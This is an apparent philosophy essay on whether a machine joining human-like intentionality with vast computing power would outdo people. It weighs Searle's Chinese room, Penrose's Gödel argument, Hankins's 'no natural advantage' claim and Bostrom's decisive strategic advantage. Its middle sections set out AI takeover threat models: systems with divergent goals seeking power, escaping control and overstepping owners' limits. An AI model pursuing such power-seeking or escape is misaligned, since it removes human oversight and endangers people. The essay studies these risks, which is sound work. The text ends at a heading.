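# Would a machine with human-like intentionality and great computing power have an advantage over humans?

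## The imagined hybrid and what it is compared with

Some philosophers of mind hold that wanting something, meaning something and planning for something are not kinds of computation. On this view, running a computer faster brings it no closer to having a desire. Suppose engineers gave a machine whatever lets people want, mean and plan, and joined it to a very powerful computer. Nobody has built such a hybrid or has much idea how to, but would it have an advantage over humans?

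In a hostile bid for a shipping company, the bidder has to want the company, understand why the founder's family might refuse to sell, and decide which shareholders to approach first. The bidder also has to do the arithmetic of valuing several hundred ships under thousands of forecasts of fuel prices and freight rates. Against a financier who works on paper, the hybrid may win on the arithmetic alone. If the financier has a computer as good as the hybrid's, it is much less clear who would win, because both can want the company, plan the bid and calculate a valuation quickly. The remaining difference is that the hybrid's wanting is directly connected to its calculating, whereas the financier has to type instructions into the computer and read the results.

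John Searle argued in 1980, with a thought experiment called the Chinese room, that running a program is not enough for understanding, and Roger Penrose argued in 1989 that human mathematical insight exceeds what any program can do. Neither was mainly asking whether machines would have an advantage over people. That question became prominent after 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book on the danger from machines that outthink people. In *Surviving the Cosmos*, a 2015 podcast episode with Sam Harris (transcript published in 2016), the physicist David Deutsch argued that people could share in any gain in speed or memory such machines had. Peter Hankins concluded in *It's not Intelligence*, an October 2016 post on his philosophy of mind blog Conscious Entities, that rebellious machines would have "no natural advantage" over anyone.

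### Aboutness, computation and agency

Searle denies that programs have intentionality, the property a mental state has when it is about something. Intentions are only one example. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality*, beliefs, hopes, judgments, love and hatred have it too. The financier's belief that the company owns 300 ships is about the company, though it is not a plan to do anything. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, thought that intentionality separates the mental from the physical. He was puzzled that a mental state can be about something that doesn't exist. A reader can love Anna Karenina, who never existed, but Cleopatra cannot kiss Caesar unless there is a Caesar. A takeover plan is likewise about a merged company that does not exist yet and may never exist.

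A state needs more than a reliable correlation with something to be about it. Tree rings correlate with a tree's age and smoke with fire, so in a sense the rings "mean" the age and the smoke "means" the fire, but rings and smoke cannot be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of Colleen, whose spots mean measles only if she has measles, whereas the sentence "Colleen currently has measles" keeps its meaning even when she is well. Thoughts, like the sentence, can be false, so they must be linked to the world in some other way than spots are.

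That link has proved hard to specify. Suppose a certain pattern of firing occurs in someone's brain when they see a dog, and occasionally when they see a fox in bad light. Intuitively, the pattern is about dogs and the fox caused an error. But the correlations alone are equally consistent with the pattern being about dogs-or-foxes, in which case there was no error. Jerry Fodor made this difficulty famous in 1984 as the disjunction problem. Philosophers have tried counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions, or only those that natural selection shaped the brain state to track, but no solution has won general agreement.

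For machines, the distinction between derived and underived meaning matters more. A red octagon at a crossroads means "stop" only because people have arranged that it should, so its meaning is derived. A thought about stopping seems to need no such arrangement. Sceptics say the contents of a computer's memory have only derived meaning, like the octagon. In the comments on Conscious Entities, Hankins said that a self-driving car's data are a model of the road only in the minds of the people who read them that way. One of his readers asked what more there could be to thinking about the future than holding data that match the world, predict it and guide action. Philosophers who explain aboutness by causes suppose that a purely physical system can have underived meaning. If they are right, the hybrid needs no special ingredient and could simply be a robot connected to the world in the right way.

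This section nevertheless accepts the sceptics' premise for the sake of argument. On that premise, computation is what Hankins called the capacity to "move numbers around according to rules". The hybrid also has an intentional faculty, which supplies real understanding, desires and plans and does not come from running a program. Calling this faculty "non-computational" can also mean, more strongly, that no program could even match its results. Penrose holds this stronger view, but Searle's argument does not depend on it.

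The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* starts from a very general definition of an agent as a being with the capacity to act. The standard conception ties action to intentionality. The financier's signing of the offer letter counts as an action because the financier's beliefs and desires caused it, but a sneeze on the letter does not. Some agents may be incapable of intentional action, and a program that pursues a target without meaning anything by it could be one of them. A tool pursues no goals of its own and serves the goals its users set. How powerful something is doesn't affect whether it is a tool. A crane is one, and on the sceptics' view the fastest computer in the world is too.

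### Who stands opposite the hybrid

Four parties come into the comparison.

| Party | Intentional faculty | Computing power | Connection between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided human | Yes | What a person can work out by hand | Within one head |
| Aided human | Yes | Equal to the hybrid's | Screen, keyboard or speech |
| Hybrid | Yes, and human-like | Very large | Direct |
| Computer without the faculty | No | Equal to the hybrid's | None |

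The hybrid would outperform an unaided human at arithmetic and anything that reduces to it. This is undisputed but implies little, because a laptop would give the human most of the same advantage. People have also relied on aids of some kind for a long time. Deutsch, in the transcript of Harris's *Surviving the Cosmos*, counts writing and language itself among the inventions that extended human memory and speed beyond what an unaided human could manage.

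Comparing the hybrid with a computer that has the same processing power but lacks human-like intentionality shows how much understanding and desire contribute, since any difference in the result must come from them. It does not show whether people are in danger, because people already have intentionality. Comparing the hybrid with a human who uses an equally powerful computer holds both intentionality and computing power fixed. The only remaining difference is how the two are connected, since the human loses time telling the computer what to do and taking in what it returns.

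How much this matters depends on the pace of the work. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's book led by Katja Grace (2014), one participant imagined an AI and a human competing to devise strategies for high-frequency trading, and expected the AI to pull ahead because it could hold more in mind and revise its strategies faster. Another replied that the realistic opponent was a human working with a narrow AI, one built for a single kind of task. The first agreed, but suspected that the human would have less and less to do. In high-frequency trading, a person cannot approve each order and has to set the rules beforehand. A takeover bid runs for months, so a few minutes at the keyboard are unlikely to lose it. But a bidder might want to check thousands of small judgments against a calculation, and a person will not bother to make most of those checks.

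Deutsch expects people to go further and put computers in their heads. Someone with a good enough implant would spend almost no time or effort exchanging information with the computer and would be hard to distinguish from the hybrid, so the aided human in the table uses only a screen, a keyboard or speech.

The comparison also assumes that people can get access to the computing power. Deutsch stated this equal-access premise in an interview with Patel, *David Deutsch*, saying that if somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, "we can use that very computer". This seems right as a claim about physics, but it is also a prediction about who will own the computers, and the hybrid may already have rented the ones people need.

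No hybrid exists to test, so any experiment has to use a stand-in, normally a present-day AI system. The sceptics would put such a system in the last row of the table. A contest between it and an aided human can measure what the human loses by working through an interface and how much fast calculation helps, but applying the result to the hybrid requires a further argument about what human-like intentionality would add.

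### Being better at a task and being decisively ahead

Winning one company would fall far short of what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (Sotala, 2018) quotes his definition of this as a lead in technology and other things sufficient for "complete world domination". In other words, its holder could prevail over everyone else combined. A hybrid that estimates the value of ships better than any financier has an advantage at that task, but for a decisive advantage it would have to beat all the financiers together, with all their computers, and then the governments and their armies.

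Participants in Grace's discussion debated whether a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One participant thought this requirement too strict, since a project could target a well-chosen part of the world, such as its armies, or steal wealth faster than the economy creates it. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, answered that even a 10,000-fold gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output, and that a 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He also doubted that AI would be better suited to theft than to production. By this reasoning, a machine that started small could be hundreds of times as productive as its rivals and still be far from having a decisive advantage, provided that the rivals noticed it.

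History gives limited guidance. Cortés and Pizarro came up in the same discussion, since each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred men. Others objected that the conquests owed much to epidemics and to the many local rebels who joined the Spanish. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI might find human allies too. The objection still has some force, because the better-armed side cannot count on allies or epidemics.

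The American monopoly on practical atomic weapons after 1945 is a closer parallel to a sudden technical lead. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, recounts that senior officers argued for a preventive war while the monopoly lasted, and that President Eisenhower recoiled from the number of people it would kill. It is uncertain whether such a war would have succeeded. One of Grace's participants pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Pimpale therefore includes willingness in the definition, counting an advantage as decisive only if its holder could stop everyone else from developing stronger technology and might plausibly choose to. Bostrom keeps ability and willingness apart, which is more useful here because whether the hybrid would want to prevail is a separate question from whether it could.

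Whether a lead is decisive also depends on the era. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may be much harder than destruction. Sotala describes a lesser level, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to threaten a catastrophe with ten million or more deaths. Reaching that level may not require unusual intelligence, since a person with an ordinary mind and authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a world war. So a hybrid that could never defeat everyone else combined might still do enormous damage, and so might an aided human in the same position.

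### Why takeover arguments need both aims and power

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes two ways AI might threaten humanity's survival. In the first, people misuse AI systems or have accidents with them, for instance by creating a lethal pathogen, and the machine needs no aims of its own. In the second, a takeover, a system adopts goals that clash with human interests and escapes control. The hybrid is relevant to the takeover route.

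The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has set out the takeover argument premise by premise. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) gives a version in which some AI systems will outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. In this version, some capable systems will also have goals that diverge from the intended ones, and will seek power to achieve them. The argument requires both superior power and divergent goals. If a machine has superior power but no aims, it does what its users want, which may still be harmful, but the threat then comes from the users. A machine with hostile aims but ordinary power is comparable to one more hostile person.

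The sceptics' case depends on neither machine having both aims and superior power. The computer without human-like intentionality has the power but no aims, while the hybrid has aims but lacks superior power if aided humans can match it.

One could resist the first part of this by denying that the aims have to be real. Searle, reviewing Bostrom's book, wrote that computers have no motivation or agency, so it is unrealistic to think they would set out to destroy anyone. MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, a 2015 reply from a research institute concerned with AI risk, points to a footnote in which Bostrom had already called "true intentionality" irrelevant to his concerns. His argument requires only a system that predicts the results of its actions and picks those that rank highest by some standard. Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, did this without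 knowing that it was playing chess. MIRI's other example is Knight Capital, a trading firm whose faulty software cost it 440 million dollars in forty-five minutes in 2012. The Knight Capital case shows that a program can do harm that nobody intended, but not that it can overcome people who are trying to stop it, which a takeover would require.

Bodies that assess the danger for governments and researchers use terms that avoid the philosophical dispute. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside human control with no clear path to regaining it. It divides the risk into capabilities, meaning what a system could do to undermine control, and propensities, meaning how often and why it does so. Both concern behaviour, so investigators can measure them without deciding whether the system means anything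 by what it does. The document judges current capabilities insufficient for loss of control, though systems already use their limited capabilities in certain scenarios. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), no one can yet reliably say from the evidence whether today's capabilities and propensities would grow into such a risk.

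## Arguments that intentionality is not computation, and what they imply about ability

Searle and Penrose both deny that understanding is a kind of computation, but they disagree about what a computer could do without it. In The New York Review of Books in February 1990, Penrose compared their positions with strong AI, the view that a mind is only a sufficiently elaborate computation, whether a brain, a microchip or a set of cogs and wheels carries it out. Searle rejects strong AI but allows that a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does and control a robot just as a person would. Penrose thinks even the simulation is impossible. Which of them is right determines whether the hybrid's intentional faculty would let it do anything that an ordinary computer could not.

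### The Chinese room

Searle targeted programs by Roger Schank and Robert Abelson that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a customer storms out of a restaurant over a burnt hamburger, such a program could correctly answer whether the customer had eaten it. In Penrose's (1990) retelling of the thought experiment, the stories, questions and answers are all in Chinese, which Searle cannot read. Searle sits in a locked room with an English version of the program's rules for handling the characters. He follows them laboriously and produces the right answers. People outside would suppose that someone in the room understood the stories, but Searle has no idea what they are about.

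He has nevertheless done everything the computer does when it runs the program. If that gave him no understanding, then running the program is not enough for understanding. Searle thought a better program would make no difference, because it would only give him more rules to follow, and he would still not learn from them what any of the characters meant.

The usual reply to Searle is that he plays only the processor, and that if anything in the room understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rules and paper. Penrose shares Searle's conclusion but makes much the same point as these critics. He says an algorithm (a step-by-step mechanical procedure) might have some awareness that the person carrying it out does not share. Searle answered in 1980 that if he memorised the rules and did all the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.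 His critics can reply that the memorised program understands even though Searle does not, and from there both sides rely mostly on intuition.

Penrose finds the argument persuasive for programs as simple as Schank and Abelson's, but not conclusive for the far more complicated ones that strong AI would require. His doubt seems fair, since nobody has a reliable intuition about what would go on in a person who had memorised a program as complicated as a brain. *The emperor's real mind* (1992), a long review of Penrose's book, distinguishes eight versions of strong AI and says that the extreme ones Searle and Penrose attack are not worth arguing for or against.

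Even if the thought experiment refutes strong AI, it puts no limit on what programs can do, because Searle assumes that the program's answers are right. Suppose a computer simulated the brain of the financier who is bidding for the shipping company. On Searle's view, the simulation would want and understand nothing, but it would send the same offer letters to the same shareholders. A computer that ran this simulation and also valued the ships could do whatever the hybrid did.

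A machine with human-like intentionality might still need less computing power to get the same result as one that simulates a brain. Simulating a brain in enough detail could take enormous computing power, which the machine with intentionality could use for other work. Searle's argument implies only that intentionality would not make any new achievement possible, and it does not show how large this saving would be.

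### Gödel's theorem and mathematical insight

Penrose's argument does put a limit on what programs can do. It rests on Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem about formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules exact enough for a machine to apply. For any consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove. He designed the statement to be true exactly when the system does not prove it. If the system proves only truths, it cannot prove this statement, because the statement would then be false. Since the system does not prove the statement, the statement is true.

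The same argument applies to computer programs, some of which never stop running. Suppose a checker examines a program and its input, and stops only when it has correctly established that the program will run forever on that input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, runs the checker on that program with the program's own text as input, and stops if the checker stops. If D were given its own text and stopped, the checker would have established that D runs forever, which is a contradiction. So D does run forever, and the checker never establishes this, although the reader can by following this argument. A programmer could add this fact to the checker, but the same method would produce another program on which the enlarged checker fails.

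Penrose thinks this shows that people can use insight to outdo any algorithm they are given, though it doesn't yet show that people aren't running algorithms themselves. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a mathematician whose reasoning followed a program could see that the program's Gödel statement was true, even though the program could not prove it. But, as Penrose acknowledges, the mathematician might not know what the program was, and so could not construct the statement.

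Penrose tries to close this gap by showing that it is absurd to suppose mathematicians judge truth by algorithm alone. A sound proof that convinces one mathematician will convince any other who grasps it, so if mathematicians do judge truth by algorithms, they must all share one. They can never know that they use this algorithm, because they would then construct its Gödel statement, see that it was true, and so go beyond the algorithm. The algorithm must therefore be so complicated or obscure that nobody could know it was valid. Yet mathematicians insist on reducing each step of an argument to something simple and obvious, rather than accepting results on the authority of obscure rules. Penrose considers this contradiction as blatant as one could hope for short of a mathematical proof, and concludes that mathematicians do not find truth by algorithm alone.

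### Replies to Penrose

The most damaging objections to this argument concern whether mathematicians can see that a system is consistent, meaning that it will never produce a contradiction. A system's Gödel statement is true only if the system is consistent, so mathematicians can't see that the statement is true without seeing that the system is consistent. George Boolos, a logician at MIT, granted in a commentary on Penrose's summary that people may be able to see this for elementary arithmetic. He denied that anyone can see it for ZF, the standard theory of sets, which can represent almost all of mathematics.

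Boolos described a distinguished set theorist who sent a colleague an apparent proof that a stronger relative of ZF was inconsistent. The colleague found an error in the proof, but had not known beforehand that there would be one. Gottlob Frege's system did turn out to be inconsistent, as Bertrand Russell showed him in a letter in 1902. According to Boolos, mathematicians can see only that *if* ZF is consistent, then its Gödel statement is true. This gives them no advantage over machines, since a formal system much weaker than ZF can prove the same conditional.

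In his commentary *Computing the thinkable* (1990), the philosopher David Chalmers explained the feeling of insight as a built-in faith that our mathematical systems are consistent. Engineers could give a machine the same faith. In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), which McDermott reviewed in *Penrose is Wrong* (1995), Penrose restated his conclusion as the claim that mathematicians do not establish truth by a "knowably sound" algorithm. This claim allows for an algorithm that occasionally errs, or a sound one that nobody can know to be sound. In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (1995), Chalmers argued that if human reasoning is a sound formal system, people should expect to be unable to see that it is consistent, so their inability to see this is not evidence against the computational view.

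The step from an obscure algorithm to an absurdity has problems too. Butterfield, in *An undefended flank*, replied that an algorithm too complex to survey is compatible with rigorous standards of proof. A student can check that each line of a proof follows from the last without knowing anything about the neurons involved. Martin Davis pointed out that a program can check proofs in standard logic line by line, so it is unsurprising that mathematicians who accept the same axioms agree about proofs. But mathematicians do not all accept the same axioms. Chalmers noted that some "see" that the axiom of choice, a principle about infinite collections, is true, while others "see" that it is false. Doyle (1990), in *Roger Penrose's The Emperor's New Mind*, added that mathematicians' shared understanding may change as they learn, so by the time they are thinking about a Gödel statement, they may no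 longer be using the system it was constructed from.

Dennett's (1989) objection in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind* matters more for the hybrid, because it concerns skill and does not depend on what anyone can know for certain. Chess is finite, so in principle a program could trace every possible game and play perfectly, but there are too many games for any computer to finish. There is probably no practical algorithm that guarantees checkmate. A machine that nearly always achieves checkmate still runs an algorithm, one for playing legal chess that happens to play very well, so the lack of a guaranteed method does not show that its skill is non-algorithmic.

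Dennett suggested that a mathematician's brain might run an algorithm for staying alive that also happens to be very good at recognising sound arguments. The algorithm would sometimes be wrong, as mathematicians sometimes are. Gödel's theorem limits what a consistent system can prove, but it doesn't limit how often a fallible program can guess right.

Penrose's defenders can still argue that humans and machines differ in principle. Even the proofs of famous conjectures that AI systems produced in 2026 were derivations from accepted axioms, and Penrose never denied that a machine could carry out derivations. His claim is about truths that can't be derived in whatever system the machine is using. But mathematicians rarely need to go outside their axioms, so a program that could find derivations better than any mathematician would be more powerful than a mathematician for nearly every purpose.

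### From a theorem to an advantage

Searle's and Penrose's positions have very different consequences for human prospects, as Penrose explained in his 1990 review of *Mind Children*. In that book, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted that robots would equal humans within forty years and welcomed the prospect of human minds moving into machines. Penrose wrote that if Searle is right and engineers follow Moravec's programme, computers will eventually do better than people and take over without being conscious, a future he called "a dismal one". On Penrose's own view, computers will never achieve genuine understanding however fast they become, and people will continue to supply the guidance and motivation.

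Doubting that machines can understand is not by itself a reason to feel safe from them. Under Searle's assumptions, an ordinary computer could be more capable than any human and at least as capable as a machine that also had human-like intentionality. Under Penrose's assumptions, a machine with such intentionality could do things that no ordinary computer could, but so could any human, since humans already have the faculty these things require.

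Even if the argument from Gödel succeeds, it is harder to say how much the faculty would add in practice. The financier gains nothing from knowing an unprovable truth about whole numbers, so Penrose needs the faculty to matter in ordinary judgment too. He thinks it operates there, from appreciating a scene to choosing what to have for dinner. He reasons that if even mathematics, with its precise rules, needs something beyond algorithms, then other kinds of thinking surely could too. This is only an analogy, and a good algorithm may still outperform a person at a task that no algorithm can perform perfectly. Deciding which shareholder to approach first could well be such a task.

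Penrose also argues from evolution. Consciousness presumably evolved because it helped animals, and he proposes that it helped by letting them make judgments about how to behave that no algorithm could make. Butterfield objected that a trait can evolve without being useful if it accompanies one that is. A polar bear's heavy coat, for example, helps the bear because it is warm, not because it is heavy. If consciousness is like the coat's weight, a machine could genuinely have it and be no more capable as a result.

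Penrose locates the non-computational ingredient in a yet-undiscovered physical theory that would bridge the gap between quantum mechanics and the physics of everyday objects. Chalmers replied that neurons might still behave algorithmically even if electrons do not. Doyle gave the example of the flip-flop, a basic electronic memory circuit. The equations that describe it are probably uncomputable, yet engineers build ordinary digital computers out of flip-flops. An uncomputable process in the brain therefore wouldn't guarantee that anything in thought or behaviour is uncomputable. Doyle was disappointed that Penrose had not considered designing physical devices that solve uncomputable problems and letting digital computers consult them as "oracles", which would come close to the hybrid.

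### Penrose on conscious objects built for a purpose

Near the end of *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose considers what might happen if someone discovered the physics behind consciousness and used it to build conscious objects. Their designers could make them specifically for the job, and they would not have to grow from a single cell or carry the leftover parts of brain and body that humans have inherited from remote ancestors. With these advantages, he suggests, they might supersede human beings, which he thinks ordinary computers can never do. But he then wonders whether consciousness might depend on that long evolutionary heritage after all.

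This is an early statement by a leading believer in non-computational minds that something like the hybrid could have an advantage. Penrose still held part of this view several years later. He told Kam Patel (1995), in *The ascendancy of man*, that harnessing the right physics could in principle make possible a "genuinely intelligent" device that was not human and perhaps not even biological, but that it would certainly not work by computing. In his 1990 summary, he preferred not to call such an object a machine and said that nobody had the physical understanding to construct one, even in principle.

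The advantage that Penrose describes comes from designing a better mind, not from attaching a fast computer to a human-like one. People could not cancel it by buying the same computer, because the financier would still have a brain that evolved for other purposes. The hybrid's faculty is only human-like, so Penrose's speculation supports a stronger machine than the one at issue here. The speculation does show that a non-computational faculty need not stay at the human level. An engineer who could build the faculty might soon learn to improve it, and Penrose's arguments give no reason to think that human insight is the best possible.

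### Living cells and complex systems

Other sceptics think intentionality depends on biology. In an essay for the website Edge, the biologist W. Tecumseh Fitch proposes that aboutness begins with "nano-intentionality", the capacity of living cells to rearrange their molecules and change their form in response to events. An amoeba does this when it engulfs a bacterium, and a muscle cell does it when it makes more myosin, a protein used in contraction, in response to jogging. When a neuron extends its branches in response to activity around it, it changes how it will process signals in future. Thoughts lead to actions, actions change what a person perceives, and perceptions alter the neurons again. Fitch argues that this loop ties thoughts to the world, and that it cannot occur in a rigid silicon chip, whose symbols have meaning only because people interpret them.

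It is not obvious why a change of form should matter so much more than a change of state. A robot's memory chips keep the same shape when it bumps into a wall, but the electric charges in them change, and those charges affect what the robot does next. Fitch would need to show that the robot's loop lacks something that the neuron's has, beyond being made of different material. He also describes nano-intentionality as an observable, mechanistic property of cells. Nothing in that description rules out a computer simulating its effects, so his position, like Searle's, sets no clear limit on machine performance.

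Fitch concludes that he does not fear an AI uprising. He worries instead about people handing responsibility to interconnected systems that do not know what they are computing about, and he treats the global financial crisis as an early example of the result. But he says his reason for feeling safe applies only until someone designs a computer with nano-intentionality, which would be a kind of hybrid. He does not argue that such a computer would be dangerous.

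In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue on mathematical grounds that no computer will ever equal human intelligence. A computer, they say, can run only what someone has put into mathematical form. They hold that the human brain and nervous system form a complex system, and that nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that would let it run on a computer. Their position is closer to Penrose's than to Searle's because it denies that a computer could simulate the brain, but unlike Penrose's, it doesn't rely on Gödel's theorem or new physics.

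The argument is weakest where it moves from saying that computers cannot copy the brain to saying that they cannot equal it. Aircraft designers do not need an accurate model of a bird, and chess programmers do not need one of a grandmaster. If computers can reach the same results by a different route, we can infer little about how powerful they can become from the impossibility of modelling a brain. Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would not master human language, a claim that later language models have made much harder to defend. If they are right about modelling, though, nobody could design the hybrid's intentionality from equations, and engineers might have to grow it from living tissue.

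### Whether behaviour is all that matters

Chalmers gave a general reply to arguments like Searle's in *The Singularity* (2010), which analyses the idea that intelligent machines will design ever more intelligent successors. He pointed out that systems with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were really conscious or intelligent. A machine that understood nothing could still defeat a government in a war, for example. This reply works well against Searle, who accepts that a computer could produce the behaviour, but not against Penrose, who denies it. Chalmers therefore had to answer the argument from Gödel separately.

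VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion about consciousness in the sense of felt experience. He treats intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve goals in many environments, as separate from consciousness, and argues that the danger to humanity rises with intelligence alone. He imagines a magic wand that makes an AI conscious but leaves its abilities unchanged. Waving it over a dumb AI would produce a conscious dumb AI, and it is hard to see how that could cause a catastrophe. VanRullen also quotes an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If someone studies a program's code and finds that running it will destroy humanity, learning that the code will also create a conscious being would not change the prediction.

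VanRullen's main conclusion is that research on existential risk should not be too concerned with artificial consciousness, but he allows two exceptions, which he regards as refinements. Consciousness might make an AI safer by enabling it to feel empathy, although he notes that humans, who presumably have empathy, have created most of the existential threats so far. It might also make AI more dangerous if some advanced abilities are impossible without it, a possibility he calls "conscious supremacy", adapting a term from the neuroscientist Ken Mogi. Companies racing to build more capable systems would then build conscious ones, intentionally or not.

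That conclusion applies less clearly to intentionality. VanRullen thinks symbols get their meaning through grounding, which is learned knowledge of how words, sights, sounds and actions go together. For example, a person who uses the word "chocolate" can also recall how chocolate smells and tastes. VanRullen links grounding to the aboutness of mental states and considers it necessary for consciousness. He also lists grounded thinking among the functions that could be useful to an advanced AI. If aboutness consists in grounding, a machine that acquires aboutness may become more capable as a result. Russell's example, in which the program's behaviour stays the same, would then not apply.

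VanRullen also assumes that the right computation could produce consciousness. If it could not, he says, AI will never be conscious, so conscious AI poses no risk. That argument would hold for an AI made only of programs, but it does not cover a device that gets its consciousness from some other physical process, as Penrose imagined, and has a computer attached.

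## The argument that the hybrid would have no advantage

Peter Hankins wrote his October 2016 post in reply to a talk by Sam Harris. Harris expected AI to keep improving until it overtook people, after which it might treat them the way builders treat the ants on a plot of land. On Conscious Entities, Hankins asked what exactly the machines would be better at. He thought Harris was treating intelligence as a single yardstick for three quite different capacities: computation, inventiveness (whatever lets people keep designing better machines) and agency. By agency he meant having desires, plans and intentions, which is roughly what the hybrid's intentional faculty supplies. His argument runs as follows:

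1. Computation, inventiveness and agency are separate, so a machine can have one without the others.
2. Agency has no superhuman degree, because something either is an agent or isn't.
3. Machines without agency can supply computing power, and perhaps inventiveness too.
4. People can use those machines as readily as a rebellious AI can.
5. So a rebellious AI has no natural advantage over people.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow. Suppose the hybrid and the financier who is bidding for the shipping company have equally good computers and equally real desires. The hybrid could still win if combining the two in one system made them more useful. If two barristers own the same law library but one knows it by heart, that one can use it in the middle of a cross-examination. Hankins therefore also needs to assume that a machine gains nothing important by combining the capacities, and that humans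 and the hybrid have equal access to computing power. If the hybrid has a computer and the financier has none, the hybrid has an advantage, even if the same computer would have worked just as well for the financier.

Hankins wrote only that the rebels would have no *natural* advantage. Taken literally, this rules out an advantage that comes from what the rebels are, but not one that comes from owning more computers, which could matter just as much in a takeover.

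### Whether the capacities are separate

In 2016 Hankins saw few signs of original thought in AI, and he suspected that mere computation might never produce any. An OpenAI model has since refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old claim about how often the same distance can occur among points on a plane. A summary of the model's reasoning took up 125 pages, according to *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. The refutation counts against Hankins's forecast but supports his argument. If the model has no agency, as he would presumably say, then original thought doesn't require agency, and people can get original ideas from a machine that has none.

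Hankins also doubted that more inventiveness or speed would make much difference. Hero of Alexandria could design a steam engine, but nobody in antiquity had the metallurgy to make strong boilers. Ideas can't be put into practice until their preconditions are met, so humans may already be inventive enough for roughly the maximum rate of progress. As for speed, people who had used spreadsheets for twenty years still had to wait for them, even though their computers had become vastly more powerful. If he is right, the hybrid would gain little from its computer even if nobody else had one. But a machine that was quick at metallurgy as well as at steam engines could make strong boilers sooner. And spreadsheets stayed slow partly because programmers kept making them do more.

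Some of his readers doubted that a useful machine could lack desires. One argued that an AI driver has to value the lives of pedestrians, or act as if it does, because a rule book covers only some of the situations it will meet. The same reader thought companies would want an engineering AI that could go beyond conventional approaches, and warned that such a system might also go beyond limits that its owners "hold more sacred". On the sceptics' premise, a machine can act as if it values something without valuing it, so the AI driver could still count as a machine without agency. But then it is less clear that a lack of agency is reassuring.

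Another reader made this point directly, replying that an AI needs only an imitation of agency to be a threat. Hankins conceded that a machine can be a threat without even pretending to have intentions, but he found an imitation much less frightening. He said that ants and bees imitate intentional behaviour in very sophisticated ways, yet an ants' nest would do badly against a human city even if the two were equal in scale. The comparison is not very convincing. Ants would lose because their behaviour is inflexible, and a better imitation could be more flexible. As the reader pointed out, arguments like Searle's place no limit on how good the imitation could get.

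This objection does not show that the hybrid would have an advantage over the financier. If anything, it makes the hybrid less special, since an ordinary computer could then rebel. But it does weaken the financier's side of the comparison, because the machines people would use against the hybrid might not reliably follow instructions.

The premise that agency has no superhuman degree is more plausible. Hankins said there is no such thing as being a million times more responsible for one's actions, and that seems right. But a toddler and a general are both agents, and only the general can conduct a campaign. Hankins could answer that the general's extra power comes from knowledge, calculation and inventiveness, all of which people can borrow from machines. That answer would be consistent, but the argument would then depend almost entirely on how well people can borrow them.

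### What a machine might gain by joining them

Katja Grace made a similar comparison in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts, 2022), pointing out that the human competitor keeps improving. An AI agent that made art would have been much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one of late 2022, who could use image generators. If people always have tools that can do whatever AI agents can do, the agents may never get an overwhelming lead.

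Grace then listed some advantages that an agent might keep. There might be no equivalent tool, for instance if training always produced agents. The agent would also have a smoother connection to its own abilities than a person has to a computer, though she expected this to matter mainly for brief, unimportant tasks. And an agent can fit every part of the work to its final goal because it knows that goal, whereas a tool that carries out one part has no information about what the part is for.

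Knowing the goal could help in the takeover bid. A financier who asks a program to value 300 ships gets only a list of values. The hybrid would know why it wanted the values, so it might notice halfway through that the founder's first ship is nearly worthless, and that promising to preserve it would cost little and might win over the family. The financier could notice this too, but only by reading the list with the family in mind.

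One could reply that the financier should just tell the program about the family. How much that would help depends on what programs can do without real understanding, and either answer is awkward for the sceptics. If the program can't use the information well, a machine that combines understanding with calculation has something that the financier and the program lack. If it can, the hybrid gains little by joining the two, but the program behaves so much like an agent that it is harder to regard as a mere tool.

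A reader of Conscious Entities objected that "as long as there's a human-in-the-loop, the loop will be slow." He thought this would apply even to people with computers in their heads, because the brain would become the slow part. But AI Impacts notes that employers may accept some loss of performance to avoid relying on a machine whose values they can't check. That would help the financier keep a job, but it wouldn't help in a conflict, where the hybrid can act without being chosen.

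*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017), published on April Fools' Day, parodies a cruder version of the argument. It gives seven mock proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human. One is that no machine could be larger than a human and that same machine combined.

The joke works because a crane and its driver are together larger than the crane, but the driver is still not as large as a crane, or safe from someone else's crane. Hankins avoids the worst of this problem because he gives each side its own machine. But a driver always adds some size to a crane, whereas a person working with a fast computer can make the pair slower than the computer alone. So it isn't true by definition that people and machines together are at least as good as machines, unless the person is willing to stand aside whenever the machine does better alone.

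### Deutsch's version, in which minds are programs

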